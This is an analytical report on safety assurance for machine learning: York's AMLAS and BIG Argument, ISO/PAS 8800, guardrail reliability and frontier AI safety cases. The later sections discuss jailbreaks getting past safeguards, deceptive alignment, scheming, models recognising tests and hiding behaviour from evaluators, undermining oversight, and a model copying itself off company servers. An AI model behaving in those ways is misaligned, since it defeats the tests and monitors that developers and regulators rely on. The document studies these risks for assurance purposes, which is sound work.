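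The remedy could depend on the root cause. If there were too few rainy images because nobody drove in storms, the data would also lack spray from lorries and reflections on wet tarmac. Adding streaks of rain to pictures of a dry road would correct the number of rainy images but not add the spray or reflections.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Qualcomm, explains what the standard means by completeness. The data must cover the conditions in which the system will work, the scenarios that matter for safety, and plausible disturbances to the input. A data set with no night-time images, for example, is incomplete for a vehicle that will drive at night. The metadata describing each image must also be complete, because a team can't count its images of heavy rain if nobody recorded the weather.

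The AMLAS conditions give a systematic list of 1,728 combinations, which is far too many to test thoroughly. The analysis in ISO/PAS 8800 helps a team decide which gaps are dangerous, but it covers only the gaps the team thinks of. A sensible team would therefore start from the AMLAS list and use the analysis to set priorities. If it chose the 40 most dangerous combinations and tested 59 independent signs in each, it would need 2,360 encounters with signs, instead of about 102,000 for all the combinations.

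The standard also has more data properties than AMLAS. Abbaspour and colleagues list nine: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. The table matches them with the AMLAS properties by their ordinary meanings.

| AMLAS property | Requirement for the stop-sign data | Closest property in ISO/PAS 8800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
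| Relevance | Images resemble those from the car's own camera | Representativeness |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign | Accuracy and correctness |
| Completeness | Images cover every viable combination of conditions | Completeness |
| Balance | There are equal numbers of every kind of sign | None with that name |

Balance can conflict with representativeness. Drivers see far more speed-limit signs than warnings about wild animals, so a data set with equal numbers of each doesn't represent what they see on the road. AMLAS allows this because a model may not learn to recognise a rare sign from a few examples. A team using both documents would have to explain which property it had prioritised in each data set.

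Independence concerns information leaking from one data set into another. Abbaspour and colleagues list two common violations, which are putting consecutive video frames into different sets and collecting all the data on the same streets. In the stop-sign example, the team sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing, but Hawkins doesn't say how it chooses them. If each physical sign appeared in 30 images and the team picked images at random, the chance that none of a sign's images would be in the test set would be 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800. Nearly every sign would then appear in both the test and development data, which would make the detector look better than it was.

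AMLAS requires independent people to collect the verification data, so the final test should expose this problem. But by then the team would already have used the misleading results to choose its model. The explicit property in ISO/PAS 8800 is an improvement here because it also applies to the earlier test.

### UL 4600 and ISO/IEC TR 5469

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is closer to SACE than to AMLAS because it requires a safety case for the whole product. Its first edition came out in April 2020, ten months before the AMLAS guidance and more than two years before SACE, so neither document could have influenced that edition. The similarities more likely come from the older practice of writing safety cases.

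UL 4600 leaves developers free to choose their own designs and test methods, but it lists many topics that the safety case must address. This makes it more useful than AMLAS for a reviewer checking a finished safety case for omissions, while AMLAS is more useful for a team deciding what to do next as it builds a model. It is hard to show with SACE that no scenarios are missing, and UL 4600's lists could help with this, although they can include only what their writers thought of.

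ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report on using AI in safety functions in any industry. It classifies AI by its role in the system and by how far existing standards can show that the technology is safe. For some simple kinds of AI, a carmaker could just follow ISO 26262. AMLAS has no comparable classification and begins once a team has a component that needs a safety case.

The 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 says it adapts TR 5469's general framework on safety properties, testing and redundancy. Its introduction also describes how it draws on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but doesn't mention AMLAS. The sources it acknowledges could therefore explain much of what it shares with York's method. The committees responsible for TR 5469 have also worked on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn its guidance into requirements.

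### Advice on self-driving vehicles in the UK

York has contributed to British policy on self-driving vehicles mostly by giving advice. John McDermid advised the Department for Transport and the Law Commission on safety and ethics. In August 2022 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, published *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles*. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy says that McDermid and Jack Stilgoe of University College London shaped its recommendations. The Department for Transport chose McDermid for its College of Experts in May 2024.

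Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in the same month. The Act requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. York's stop-sign example uses almost the same comparison. But the Law Commission had consulted the public on this benchmark years before Paterson and colleagues published the example, so York probably took the idea from policy.

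Advice may well have affected policy even if the text shows no sign of it. York's own account of its advisers isn't enough to establish that it did, because ministers and officials also listen to companies, lawyers and other academics.

The evidence of York's influence is better for PAS 1882, a BSI specification published in 2021. It covers the data that organisations should collect during trials of automated vehicles so that investigators can find out what caused an incident. Mark Nicholson of York was on the steering group, and the Centre describes him as an author. York staff clearly helped to write the specification, but it is about investigating incidents, not arguing beforehand that a learned component is safe.

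Nicholson also teaches courses on autonomous systems and machine learning to organisations including the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves new types of vehicle. McDermid joined the board of the Health and Safety Executive in 2019 and has advised it on how to regulate AI. Inspectors could therefore learn York's ideas even if no official document mentions them.

### Healthcare

Healthcare provides the clearest civilian example of a public body building on AMLAS. NHS Digital, which ran national IT services for the health service in England until it became part of NHS England in 2023, wrote *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*. The guidance gives healthcare considerations for people to review while they apply AMLAS, and it makes sense only to someone using the method.

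NHS Digital had close ties to York. It organised conferences on healthcare AI with York's programme in 2022, and Ibrahim Habli had worked with the NHS on the safety of digital systems since 2015. Such cooperation may make guidance more practical, but NHS Digital's lack of independence makes the guidance weak evidence that AMLAS is better than the alternatives. The existence of the guidance also does not show that hospitals or suppliers have used it.

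There is much less evidence that York influenced BS 30440, a British standard for validating healthcare AI. York's programme publicised the public consultation on the draft in October 2022, but that doesn't show that the programme helped write or change the standard. BSI published the standard in 2023 as a set of criteria that auditors can check a product against. Auditors can apply such criteria more consistently than they can judge a safety argument, but a product may meet every criterion and still have a hazard specific to one hospital.

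In January 2025 York announced CERSI-AI, a centre of excellence in regulatory science for AI and digital health, to help regulators balance innovation with safe use. CERSI-AI could give York's researchers another way to reach regulators, but its work would count as influence on regulation only if it changed what regulators ask for or accept.

### What binds anyone in late 2026

None of these standards is compulsory simply because a standards body published it. ISO/PAS 8800 states its requirements with "shall", but they apply only to a company that chooses to conform or whose customer writes the standard into a contract. TR 5469 is even weaker, because a technical report only provides information. A court or regulator might still ask why a carmaker had ignored a published standard on the hazards of its own technology.

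The English health service's compulsory clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, have long required the makers and users of health software to produce a clinical safety case. A supplier could use AMLAS and the NHS Digital supplement to write the part about machine learning, but the supplement is only guidance.

ISO/PAS 8800 was still in its first edition in mid-2026. In June, ISO listed that edition's status as published, and in July the Swedish standards institute (SIS) listed its identical version, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2025), as valid. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard. A PAS normally lasts three years, and ISO can extend it once before having to replace or withdraw it. The first three-year period ends in December 2027, so the working group that Burton convenes will soon have to consider whether to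 turn the specification into a full standard.

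## The BIG Argument, 2025: adding general-purpose models

York designed AMLAS for conventional models such as image classifiers, and Paterson and colleagues left out large language models, which learn to write by training on huge amounts of text. But developers are already trying to put language models into cars and hospitals. York had included them in the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) Argument a few months before Paterson and colleagues' paper.

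### How the arguments fit together

Habli and colleagues define a general-purpose model as one that its makers created without explicitly considering the final system. Their BIG Argument arranges separate safety arguments in layers. The table shows how the argument might look for a hypothetical tool that uses a language model to draft hospital discharge letters.

| Argument | Main claim for the letter-drafting tool | Basis |
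| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics | The benefits and remaining risks fall fairly on patients and staff | PRAISE |
| System | The tool is sufficiently safe in this hospital, where a pharmacist checks each letter | SACE |
| Purpose-specific model | The adapted model meets its safety requirements for discharge letters | AMLAS |
| General-purpose model | The underlying model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | A new pattern |

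One ethics argument can cover several systems. For example, a navigation service for aircraft might need one system argument for its ground equipment and another for the equipment on board. Below each system argument, the team adds an argument for every model the system uses, either purpose-specific or general-purpose depending on the model's intended use. An optional link connects the two kinds of model argument, because developers often make a purpose-specific model by adapting a general-purpose one.

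A language model that only drafts discharge letters has a specific purpose, so its argument should follow AMLAS, even though York wrote AMLAS mainly for other kinds of model. Habli and colleagues suggest that a team could use this argument to justify retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. They don't otherwise adapt the six stages for language models, or say what the optional link should establish. A team that skipped AMLAS and used only the general-purpose argument could show that the model won't help anyone build a weapon, but not that it copies drug doses correctly.

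### What the general-purpose pattern contains

Habli and colleagues adapted the pattern from a 2024 proposal by Clymer and co-authors. A team using it lists the model's capabilities and, for each one, argues either that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The controls can include training the model to behave well by itself, or having credible AI advisers oversee it. York's version requires the team to define terms such as "unacceptable outcomes" and "credible AI advisors", which makes the argument easier to challenge.

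Most of the rest is a placeholder. The evidence is supposed to come from evaluations (tests of what a model can do), independent audits and red teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. The pattern has no equivalent of AMLAS's 18 activities, and it doesn't explain how to find all the capabilities, how many tests to run or how independent the testers should be. An incomplete list of capabilities would weaken the conclusion, just as a missing hazard weakens a SACE argument.

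The only worked example is a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the British and American AI safety institutes, which examined its biological, cyber and software-development capabilities and its safeguards. The American institute found that "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, could make it help with potentially harmful requests, which is evidence against relying on the safeguards. Habli and colleagues reply that these safeguards are only one of several measures and that a team has to justify the whole set, but they don't write out that justification for Claude.

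They also say that research on such arguments is at an early stage and hasn't had independent scrutiny, and they call for case studies. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025) made a stronger claim in its launch announcement, calling the BIG Argument a "sustainable, scalable and practical solution". In the same announcement, Habli called it an "actionable position paper" and a first step, which describes the general-purpose part much better.

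### Does a model have any safety apart from its use?

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish two traditions. Downstream safety is the traditional engineering approach of assessing a product where people will use it. Upstream safety concerns what a general-purpose model can do, before anyone has chosen a use for it. York holds that risk can only be assessed downstream.

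The car standard ISO 26262 lets a supplier analyse a part "out of context", before knowing which vehicle it will go into, but this can be difficult. McDermid and colleagues describe a flat electric motor, on which one of them advised, that a carmaker might put on every wheel, on the rear wheels only, or on the back axle and each front wheel. They found that analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

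Habli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Google DeepMind treats a model's ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat as a critical capability. Habli and colleagues reply that such a model acts as a public source of knowledge or a search tool, and that harm also requires a person who wants to hurt others and has the resources to use the knowledge. They conclude that the model does not "on its own, have the capability of producing harm".

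This is also true of the wet staircase, which harms nobody until someone walks on it. The disagreement is partly about the definition of a hazard. Under Defence Standard 00-56, a model that can help people make weapons is a hazard wherever it is, and only the risk depends on the context. McDermid and colleagues define a hazard more narrowly, as a situation that could give rise to harm, so they say DeepMind's capabilities are not hazards.

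As York says, the risk depends on the context, but releasing the model is also a context, and the developer can assess the risk there without waiting for a hospital or a carmaker to choose a use. Suppose one person in a million has both the will and the means to misuse the knowledge. If a hospital gives the model to 500 staff, the chance that at least one of them is such a person is about one in 2,000. If the developer offers the model to 100 million people, it should expect about 100 such people among them.

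Some risks are present in every use of a model. For example, the model might hide some of its behaviour during tests. In the terms Hawkins uses for challenges to safety arguments, this would undercut the evidence without showing that any particular claim was false. The hospital's and the carmaker's tests would both provide weaker evidence, however well each team had described its own operating context. Neither team is well placed to investigate, because the cause lies in the training of a model they didn't build.

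Many products may also depend on the same model. Suppose 50 hospitals use unrelated tools, each of which fails on one day in 1,000. The chance that all 50 fail on the same day is negligible. If the tools instead share a model and the failures come from its supplier, all 50 fail together about once every three years. Each hospital's safety case could be correct about its own tool, but nobody would have assessed the combined failure.

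In engineering, a common cause failure happens when one underlying problem, such as a flood, makes several things fail at about the same time. A "particular risk" is a failure with far-reaching consequences, such as an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines. McDermid and colleagues classify DeepMind's critical capabilities as particular risks, and say that the ability to speed up AI research could be a common cause of the others.

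Habli and colleagues concede in their conclusion that some capabilities are "concerning regardless of the specific context", such as hiding behaviours during testing and undermining oversight. They would not label these safe or unsafe. They say developers should establish with high confidence that their models don't do these things, and teams should assess the safety risk once they know the use. In practice this means assuring the model before anyone has chosen a use, which is most of what upstream researchers want. This position also fits the general-purpose pattern, whose main claim is about the model's capabilities, better than the statement that a model cannot produce harm on its own does.

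### Guardrails

Developers often rely on guardrails, which block harmful requests or answers. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy published a white paper on guardrails in December 2024. A month later, McDermid and colleagues asked whether common mode failure could help assess how strong guardrails are. A common mode failure occurs when parts fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a design.

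A standard formula from reliability engineering, the beta-factor model, shows how much this could matter. Suppose a harmful request has to pass three guardrails, each of which misses a share p of such requests. If a fraction β of the misses are common to all three, the chance that a request passes them all is about:

βp + [(1 − β)p]³

If p is 1% and the filters have no common misses, one request in a million gets through. If β is 10%, about one in 1,000 does. Three filters that the same company trained on the same jailbreak examples could easily share that many misses, so a team would need evidence that the filters fail on different requests.

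McDermid and colleagues also discuss DeepMind's plan for safety cases that keep incidents below a set number. They point out that for the most severe harms, any number above zero seems highly undesirable. They suggest counting an incident each time a guardrail triggers, since several guardrails would still have to fail before anyone came to harm. Such counts would give early warning of attacks that the guardrails catch, but would not include a jailbreak that gets past all of them unnoticed.

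*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a limit on guardrails for language models that can produce any finite text. A guard program can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many acceptable ones. The proof gives no error rates and does not show that guardrails are useless.

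This result gives some support to York's emphasis on use. Nobody has an algorithm that decides whether an arbitrary answer is harmful, but a hospital can require the tool to put each dose in a separate field, and an ordinary program can then check whether the number matches the prescription. Narrowing the tool's job lets a team enforce more of the safety policy exactly. The check would still pass a dose the doctor prescribed wrongly.

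### Taking a language model through AMLAS

The first stage of AMLAS, scoping, applies almost unchanged to the letter-drafting tool, because the component's safety requirements don't depend on the learning technique. The team asks what happens if a letter contains the wrong dose or omits an allergy, and how many such errors the pharmacist would catch. The team must also restrict the tool to letters. If doctors can type any question into it, the analysis of discharge letters no longer covers how they use it.

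Scoping is harder in a vehicle. *HySAFE-AI* (2025) contrasts cars that have separate components for perception, prediction, planning and control with newer "end-to-end" designs, in which one model turns sensor data directly into driving commands. The end-to-end design avoids errors where components connect, but its failures are difficult to analyse. It has no separate stop-sign detector, for example, for which a team could set requirements. Because the model does nearly the whole driving task, its requirements are nearly those of the car, and the first stage of AMLAS merges into SACE.

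The second stage, in which engineers restate the requirements as measurable properties of the model, needs new measures because a discharge letter, unlike the box around a stop sign, can have many acceptable versions. The team could check doses automatically and have clinicians read the letters for other errors, such as an invented follow-up appointment. Having another language model read them would be cheaper, but its mistakes would affect the result. If it finds no serious errors in 3,000 letters, the sampling formula gives an upper limit of one in 1,000 for the serious errors it can detect. If it detects only half of all serious errors, the limit for all of them is one in 500.

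Robustness tests also need new conditions. Instead of rain, fog and glare, the team might test misspellings, unusual abbreviations, contradictory notes and instructions hidden in a document. These have no natural scale like the density of fog, so it is harder to say what range the tests cover.

In the third stage, on data, the hospital can justify any letters it uses to adapt the model and the documents that the retrieval software searches, but not the supplier's training data if the supplier doesn't disclose them. The stop-sign example had a smaller version of this problem, because its developers started from a network trained for a truck. With a rented language model, nearly all the training data are hidden from the hospital.

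Undisclosed training data also weaken the final tests. The hospital may test the model on published case reports that the supplier used for training, and the model could score well because it has memorized them. The team can avoid this by testing on recent private records, provided its contract prevents the supplier from keeping the records and training the next version on them.

The fourth stage fails for most of a closed model. The hospital can keep a development log only for its own choices, such as the instructions it gives the model and any extra training. It also loses a way to fix problems. Habli and colleagues describe such a fix for the sepsis model that recommends doses of vasopressors. A sudden change of dose can harm the patient, so the researchers added a penalty to the model's loss function:

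λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

Here V is the change from the previous dose, in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They also gave the model the relative change in dose as an input. On the same 2,160 dose decisions, this reduced large changes considerably.

| Who chose the doses | Share of decisions with a large change |
| --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 3% |
| Original model | 35% |
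| Retrained model | 8% |

The retrained model still made sharp dose changes more than twice as often as clinicians did, and the figures don't show whether patients would have done better. But the link between the clinical hazard and the mathematics is clear, and anyone can check it. A hospital that rents a language model usually can't add a term to its loss function, but it can tell the model what not to do, filter its output, and test whether these measures work.

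Without full arguments about data and training, the safety case has to rely mostly on the fifth stage, verification. Independent tests on difficult cases are as useful for a language model as for a detector, but today's language models are far too large for the tools that produce formal proofs. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model that passes a test on a patient's record may fail the same test the next time. If the model gets a particular patient's dose wrong 2% of the time, the team would have to run the test 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake.

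The sixth stage, deployment, still works until the supplier changes the model. The team can test the tool with real hospital software, record the errors it expects and monitor the letters in use. After an update, however, the test results are evidence about an older model. Suppose the hospital needs 3,000 letters without a serious error, each takes a clinician five minutes to check, and the supplier updates the model every three months. Clinicians would spend about 1,000 hours a year repeating this one test. If the supplier doesn't announce an update, the hospital may not know that it needs to repeat the test.

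Much therefore depends on how the team obtains the model.

| What the team can do | Model it trains itself | Model it downloads | Model it rents as a service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check the training data | Yes | Usually only the data it adds | Usually only the data it adds |
| Change how the model learns | Yes | During further training | Only as far as the supplier allows |
| Keep the version it tested | Yes | Yes | Only while the supplier offers it |

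A downloadable model suits AMLAS better than a rented one because the team can freeze it. But its misuse is harder to prevent, since anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. A hospital's safety engineers and a specialist in biological weapons could therefore disagree about which model is safer, and both could be right about the risk they were assessing.

### SAFER-ADS and frontier AI in cars

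York is trying to extend its methods to such models in the SAFER-ADS project ("Towards Safety Assurance of Frontier AI for Automated Driving Systems"). The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) announced in April that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, had granted the project £460,000. Simon Burton leads the team.

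The researchers planned to simulate real driving scenarios and study how safety assurance changes as it moves from narrow components, such as object classifiers, to AI with a broader role. They also planned to write a safety case compatible with current car standards. The plan is close to the case study Habli and colleagues had called for. York does not appear to have published results under the project's name.

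*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that take in images and language and produce actions, warns that such a model may hallucinate an object or misinterpret traffic. The car might then brake unnecessarily or fail to detect a pedestrian. Like SMIRK, SAFER-ADS works only in simulation, so it will also have difficulty reproducing the unusual real-world sights that provoke hallucinations.

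The grant came from ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which has since changed direction. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could control systems such as energy networks with quantitative safety guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million award for machine-learning research and later moved the programme's applications work towards cybersecurity.

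According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, existing application projects will run to their scheduled end, but the planned second round for physical systems will not go ahead. Given its subject, SAFER-ADS is probably one of the existing application projects. If so, York can finish it but will need other funding to extend it, unless ARIA grants it one of the few extensions it is considering.

One of ARIA's reasons bears on York's claim about context. ARIA meant the applications work to demonstrate a restricted way of offering AI that would be much less risky than general-purpose chat. It says that rapid progress has disproved its assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A safety case for a restricted product can still protect the people who depend on it, but it does not reduce the risk from someone who uses the same model without the restrictions.

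A second York project in the programme, ULTIMATE, is less exposed to the change. The project, led by Radu Calinescu, develops mathematical models of uncertainty that could support proofs about AI systems. ARIA lists it under the theory behind its tools, and has not changed the contracts or funding for that work.

York's newer work on language models also includes the critique of frontier safety cases by Feakins, Habli and Morgan. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites the BIG Argument and presents patterns for SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model. It comes from researchers at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo and York University in Canada, which is unrelated to the University of York.

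## The dispute over safety cases for frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

York adapted the general-purpose part of the BIG Argument from a 2024 proposal by Joshua Clymer and co-authors. In 2026 York researchers criticised that proposal and much of the work that followed it. The proposal and the later work concern safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. These safety cases usually address catastrophes and often don't depend on any one use of the model.

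### Four arguments that a model won't cause a catastrophe

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) say a developer has to show that the chance of its AI causing a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below a threshold, for example 0.1%. Their examples of a catastrophe are thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. The threshold applies to one developer and one period, so the total risk could be much higher. If five developers each renewed a safety case every three months for ten years, and only just met the 0.1% threshold each time, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%.

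The method borrows from failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a machine can fail and the effects of each failure. The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including any monitoring software and human reviewers. It then lists specific unacceptable outcomes, such as a copy of the model leaving the company's servers, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. Finally, it divides the deployment into subsystems and assesses each one alone, then all of them together, because many copies of a model might be able to do something that one copy could not.

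For each subsystem, the developer can use four types of argument. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this table as models become more capable.

| Argument | Claim about the model | Where it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | It couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Testers overlook a way of using it |
| Control | It couldn't cause one under the restrictions around it | The model or a user gets past the restrictions |
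| Trustworthiness | It could cause one, but reliably behaves as intended | It behaves differently in use than in tests |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it safe | The advisers are wrong or dishonest |

Even the first type takes a lot of work. Suppose the developer wants to show that a model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon. A red team lists the methods someone might use to get this help, then designs test tasks that the model would have to complete for any of these methods to work. The developer trains the model on these tasks, so that lack of practice can't explain a failure. If the model still fails, the developer argues that it couldn't help with a real weapon. The conclusion depends on the red team being nearly as inventive as real attackers, who may later connect the model to software that didn't exist during the tests.

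Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful models, and none got full marks on all three. The best-rated arguments included monitoring and "externalized reasoning", which relies on the model working through problems in text that people can read.

Two other publications from 2024 defined the subject more broadly. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) wrote that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop (which included design and training) as well as to deploy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defined a safety case as an argument that a system is safe in a particular "training or deployment context".

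AISI planned to produce sketches of safety cases because nobody knew enough to write full ones for models much more advanced than those of 2024. The writer of a sketch guesses the details of one safety method and its evidence so that other people can look for flaws. AISI wanted the evidence to include failed attempts by a well-motivated red team to break the method, and facts about how the company is organised.

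### York's objections

Feakins and colleagues published their critique as a preprint in March 2026, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July. They list 13 papers and company policies as examples of the frontier approach and say that none of the work on safety cases had been formally peer reviewed.

Their main objection is that frontier safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. The developer finishes a model, tests it, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe to deploy. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not just because none crashed in testing. For a model, such decisions include what to remove from the training data and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people can't read. A safety case should also cover the years from release until the developer withdraws the model.

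The objection is fair to Clymer and colleagues, who say they focus on deployment decisions, although they include use inside the company and want auditors to withdraw approval if new evidence invalidates a safety case. It is less fair to AISI and to Buhl and colleagues, whose definitions cover training. Feakins and colleagues accept that Buhl and colleagues discuss the whole life of a system, but only briefly. The objection is stronger when narrowed to the claim that frontier researchers have said much more about tests on finished models than about evidence from earlier stages.

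Feakins and colleagues also object to AISI researchers' proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because dividing the argument by stage could hide connections between stages. Yet AMLAS has a separate argument about data, and the BIG Argument has one for each model. Dividing an argument seems reasonable if someone checks how the parts fit together.

The second objection is about how hazards are defined. The frontier literature mostly starts from a few dangerous capabilities and a high threshold of harm. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model's pursuit of a goal its developers didn't intend becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. The same flaw could be a nuisance in a chatbot and deadly in a power station. A threshold is a sensible way to set priorities, but a team that uses it to define hazards may never examine flaws that fall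 below it.

Their own treatment of extreme harm has a problem too. In a passage of the preprint that the published version leaves out, they observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the risk seems infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty, but ALARP makes it worse. If the benefit of a precaution is infinite, no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate to it, so the company could never stop adding precautions. To avoid this, it would have to put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a limit on its probability, as Clymer and colleagues do.

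Clymer and colleagues want regulators to review "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Their risk case is an opposing argument that the system is dangerous, so that reviewers can put it "on trial". This is close to the search for rebuttals that York's Richard Hawkins recommends. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, which were meant to replace safety cases. This reply is also unconvincing, because the ministry mainly rejected Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename the safety case.

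Frontier AI researchers justify safety cases partly by their long use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if the frontier versions leave out the techniques those industries use. That is true, but including those techniques would not be enough either. In 2021 Habli, one of the three authors, described the evidence for the value of safety cases as "poor".

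### York's example argument

Feakins and colleagues drew a safety argument in GSN to show what they want. Its main claim is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to" a catastrophic impact in its operational context. They divide this claim between two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training or tests while pursuing different aims. The other is output that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, they argue that controls are sufficient at three stages. This table summarises the evidence. X stands for numbers that a developer would fill in.

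| Stage | Deceptive alignment | Weapons-related output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | Training made the model's written reasoning X% more faithful, and fewer than X% of examples showed signs that it knew it was under test | Filtering the training data reduced harmful output by X%, and later training reduced it by a further X% |
| Deployment | Deliberative alignment reduced the risk by X% | Red-teamers needed more than X hours to get past the model's written rules, and only verified users have full access |
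| After deployment | Monitoring detects unfaithful reasoning with X% accuracy | Monitoring catches harmful output at a rate of X% |

The example meets one important part of their standard by including evidence from before and after release. A developer that followed the example would have to say what it did about weapons information in the training data, and couldn't rely only on tests of the finished model.

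The example is much weaker on hazards. Its list of hazardous events contains only these two items and "etc". A marker on the diagram calls for confidence that the list is complete, but no analysis supports this. The example also gives no estimate of how likely or severe either event is, although Feakins and colleagues define risk by likelihood and severity. They give two illustrations of the operational context, critical transport infrastructure and public access over the internet, which would need very different safety cases.

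The links between claims and evidence are also weak. Feakins and colleagues criticise a frontier template for supporting a claim about cyberattacks with evidence but no argument connecting the two. Their own lowest claims have the same structure. If training raised the share of faithful reasoning from 20% to 40%, that would be a 100% increase, but the model's reasoning would still be unfaithful most of the time, and the diagram includes no explanation of why the control would be sufficient. In another branch, the claim is that oversight by a second model limited deception, but the evidence appears to be deliberative alignment, which trains the first model to recall and reason about safety rules before it answers.

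The example from Feakins and colleagues has the same kinds of gap that they find in the frontier sketches, although blanks are normal in an argument pattern and they present the example as a basic illustration to build on. It also leaves out the organisation around the model, even though they say this matters more as models become more capable.

### Greenblatt's doubts and the case for departing from industry

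Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. He argued in 2025 that writing a safety case harms people's thinking because they are trying to show that the model is safe. Leveson had made much the same criticism of industrial safety cases. Greenblatt also doubts that companies could write strong safety cases for very capable models within about four years, or that they would stop if they couldn't. Clymer has since said that risk reports are the better choice in the near term, partly because safety cases take more work.

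Feakins and colleagues see Greenblatt's criticism as support for theirs, because they think a proper safety case should bring together evidence about risk throughout development. This answers his complaint that safety cases distract from collecting evidence, but not his complaint about bias, because the people who collect the evidence would still know which conclusion their employer wanted.

The choice between a safety case and a risk report depends largely on whether anyone can stop a release. A company can report a 5% risk of catastrophe and release the model anyway, but it couldn't honestly complete a safety case on the same evidence. If a regulator or board would block the release for lack of a safety case, the safety case gives more protection. If the release would go ahead regardless, the company has a strong reason to write a misleading safety case, and the public would learn more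 from the risk report.

Other researchers defend some departures from industrial practice. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers design an aircraft to a specification, while developers train a language model to predict text and find out afterwards what it can do. Evaluators can't check many of its answers against a single correct one, so they may have to compare the model with people or existing systems. The supplier may also change the model after it has been assessed. AISI likewise cites the lack of established theory and practice in frontier AI.

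These are good reasons for an AI developer to rely more on tests after training than an aircraft maker would. A developer can't fully analyse the hazards of an ability before discovering that the model has it. The same reasons support York's demand for assessment throughout the system's life, because a new ability or a supplier's update can make an earlier argument out of date. Lee and colleagues also want developers to update safety cases continually.

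### When a model recognises a test

York and the frontier researchers both use test results as evidence of how a model will behave once deployed. Clymer and colleagues identify two ordinary reasons why this evidence may mislead. Users may treat the model differently than testers do, for example by trying harder to get around its safeguards. Some dangerous inputs are also too rare to appear in a test. Suppose one conversation in 10 million triggers catastrophic behaviour. A developer that tests a million conversations has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service that handles 100 million conversations daily.

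A more difficult problem arises if the model can tell that it is being tested. Let m be the rate at which it misbehaves when it believes the situation is real, and a the share of tests that it recognises. If it always behaves well in those, testers will observe a rate of only:

r = (1 − a) × m

If a model behaves well in the 90% of tests it recognises, but misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real, testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of tests. A larger sample doesn't correct this underestimate. A clean result in 3,000 tests would normally put an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of misbehaviour, but if the model recognised 90% of them, only 300 were informative and the limit is 1%. If it recognised them all, testers would learn nothing about its behaviour elsewhere.

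Feakins and colleagues use a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, as an example of risk reduction. The two organisations reported that a training method called deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The training may have made the model more honest, better at recognising tests, or both. A safety case that used this result would need to compare how often the model recognised the tests before and after training.

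By September 2026, OpenAI was telling developers in new guidelines to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and to set thresholds that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

It is hard to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. One of the main ways is to read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls a model more "monitorable" if, for example, it writes down an intention to cheat. Suppose a model mentions being tested in 40% of 3,000 runs. The developer might count the other 1,800 as informative. But if the model mentions only half of the tests it recognises, it recognised 80% of them, and only 600 runs were informative.

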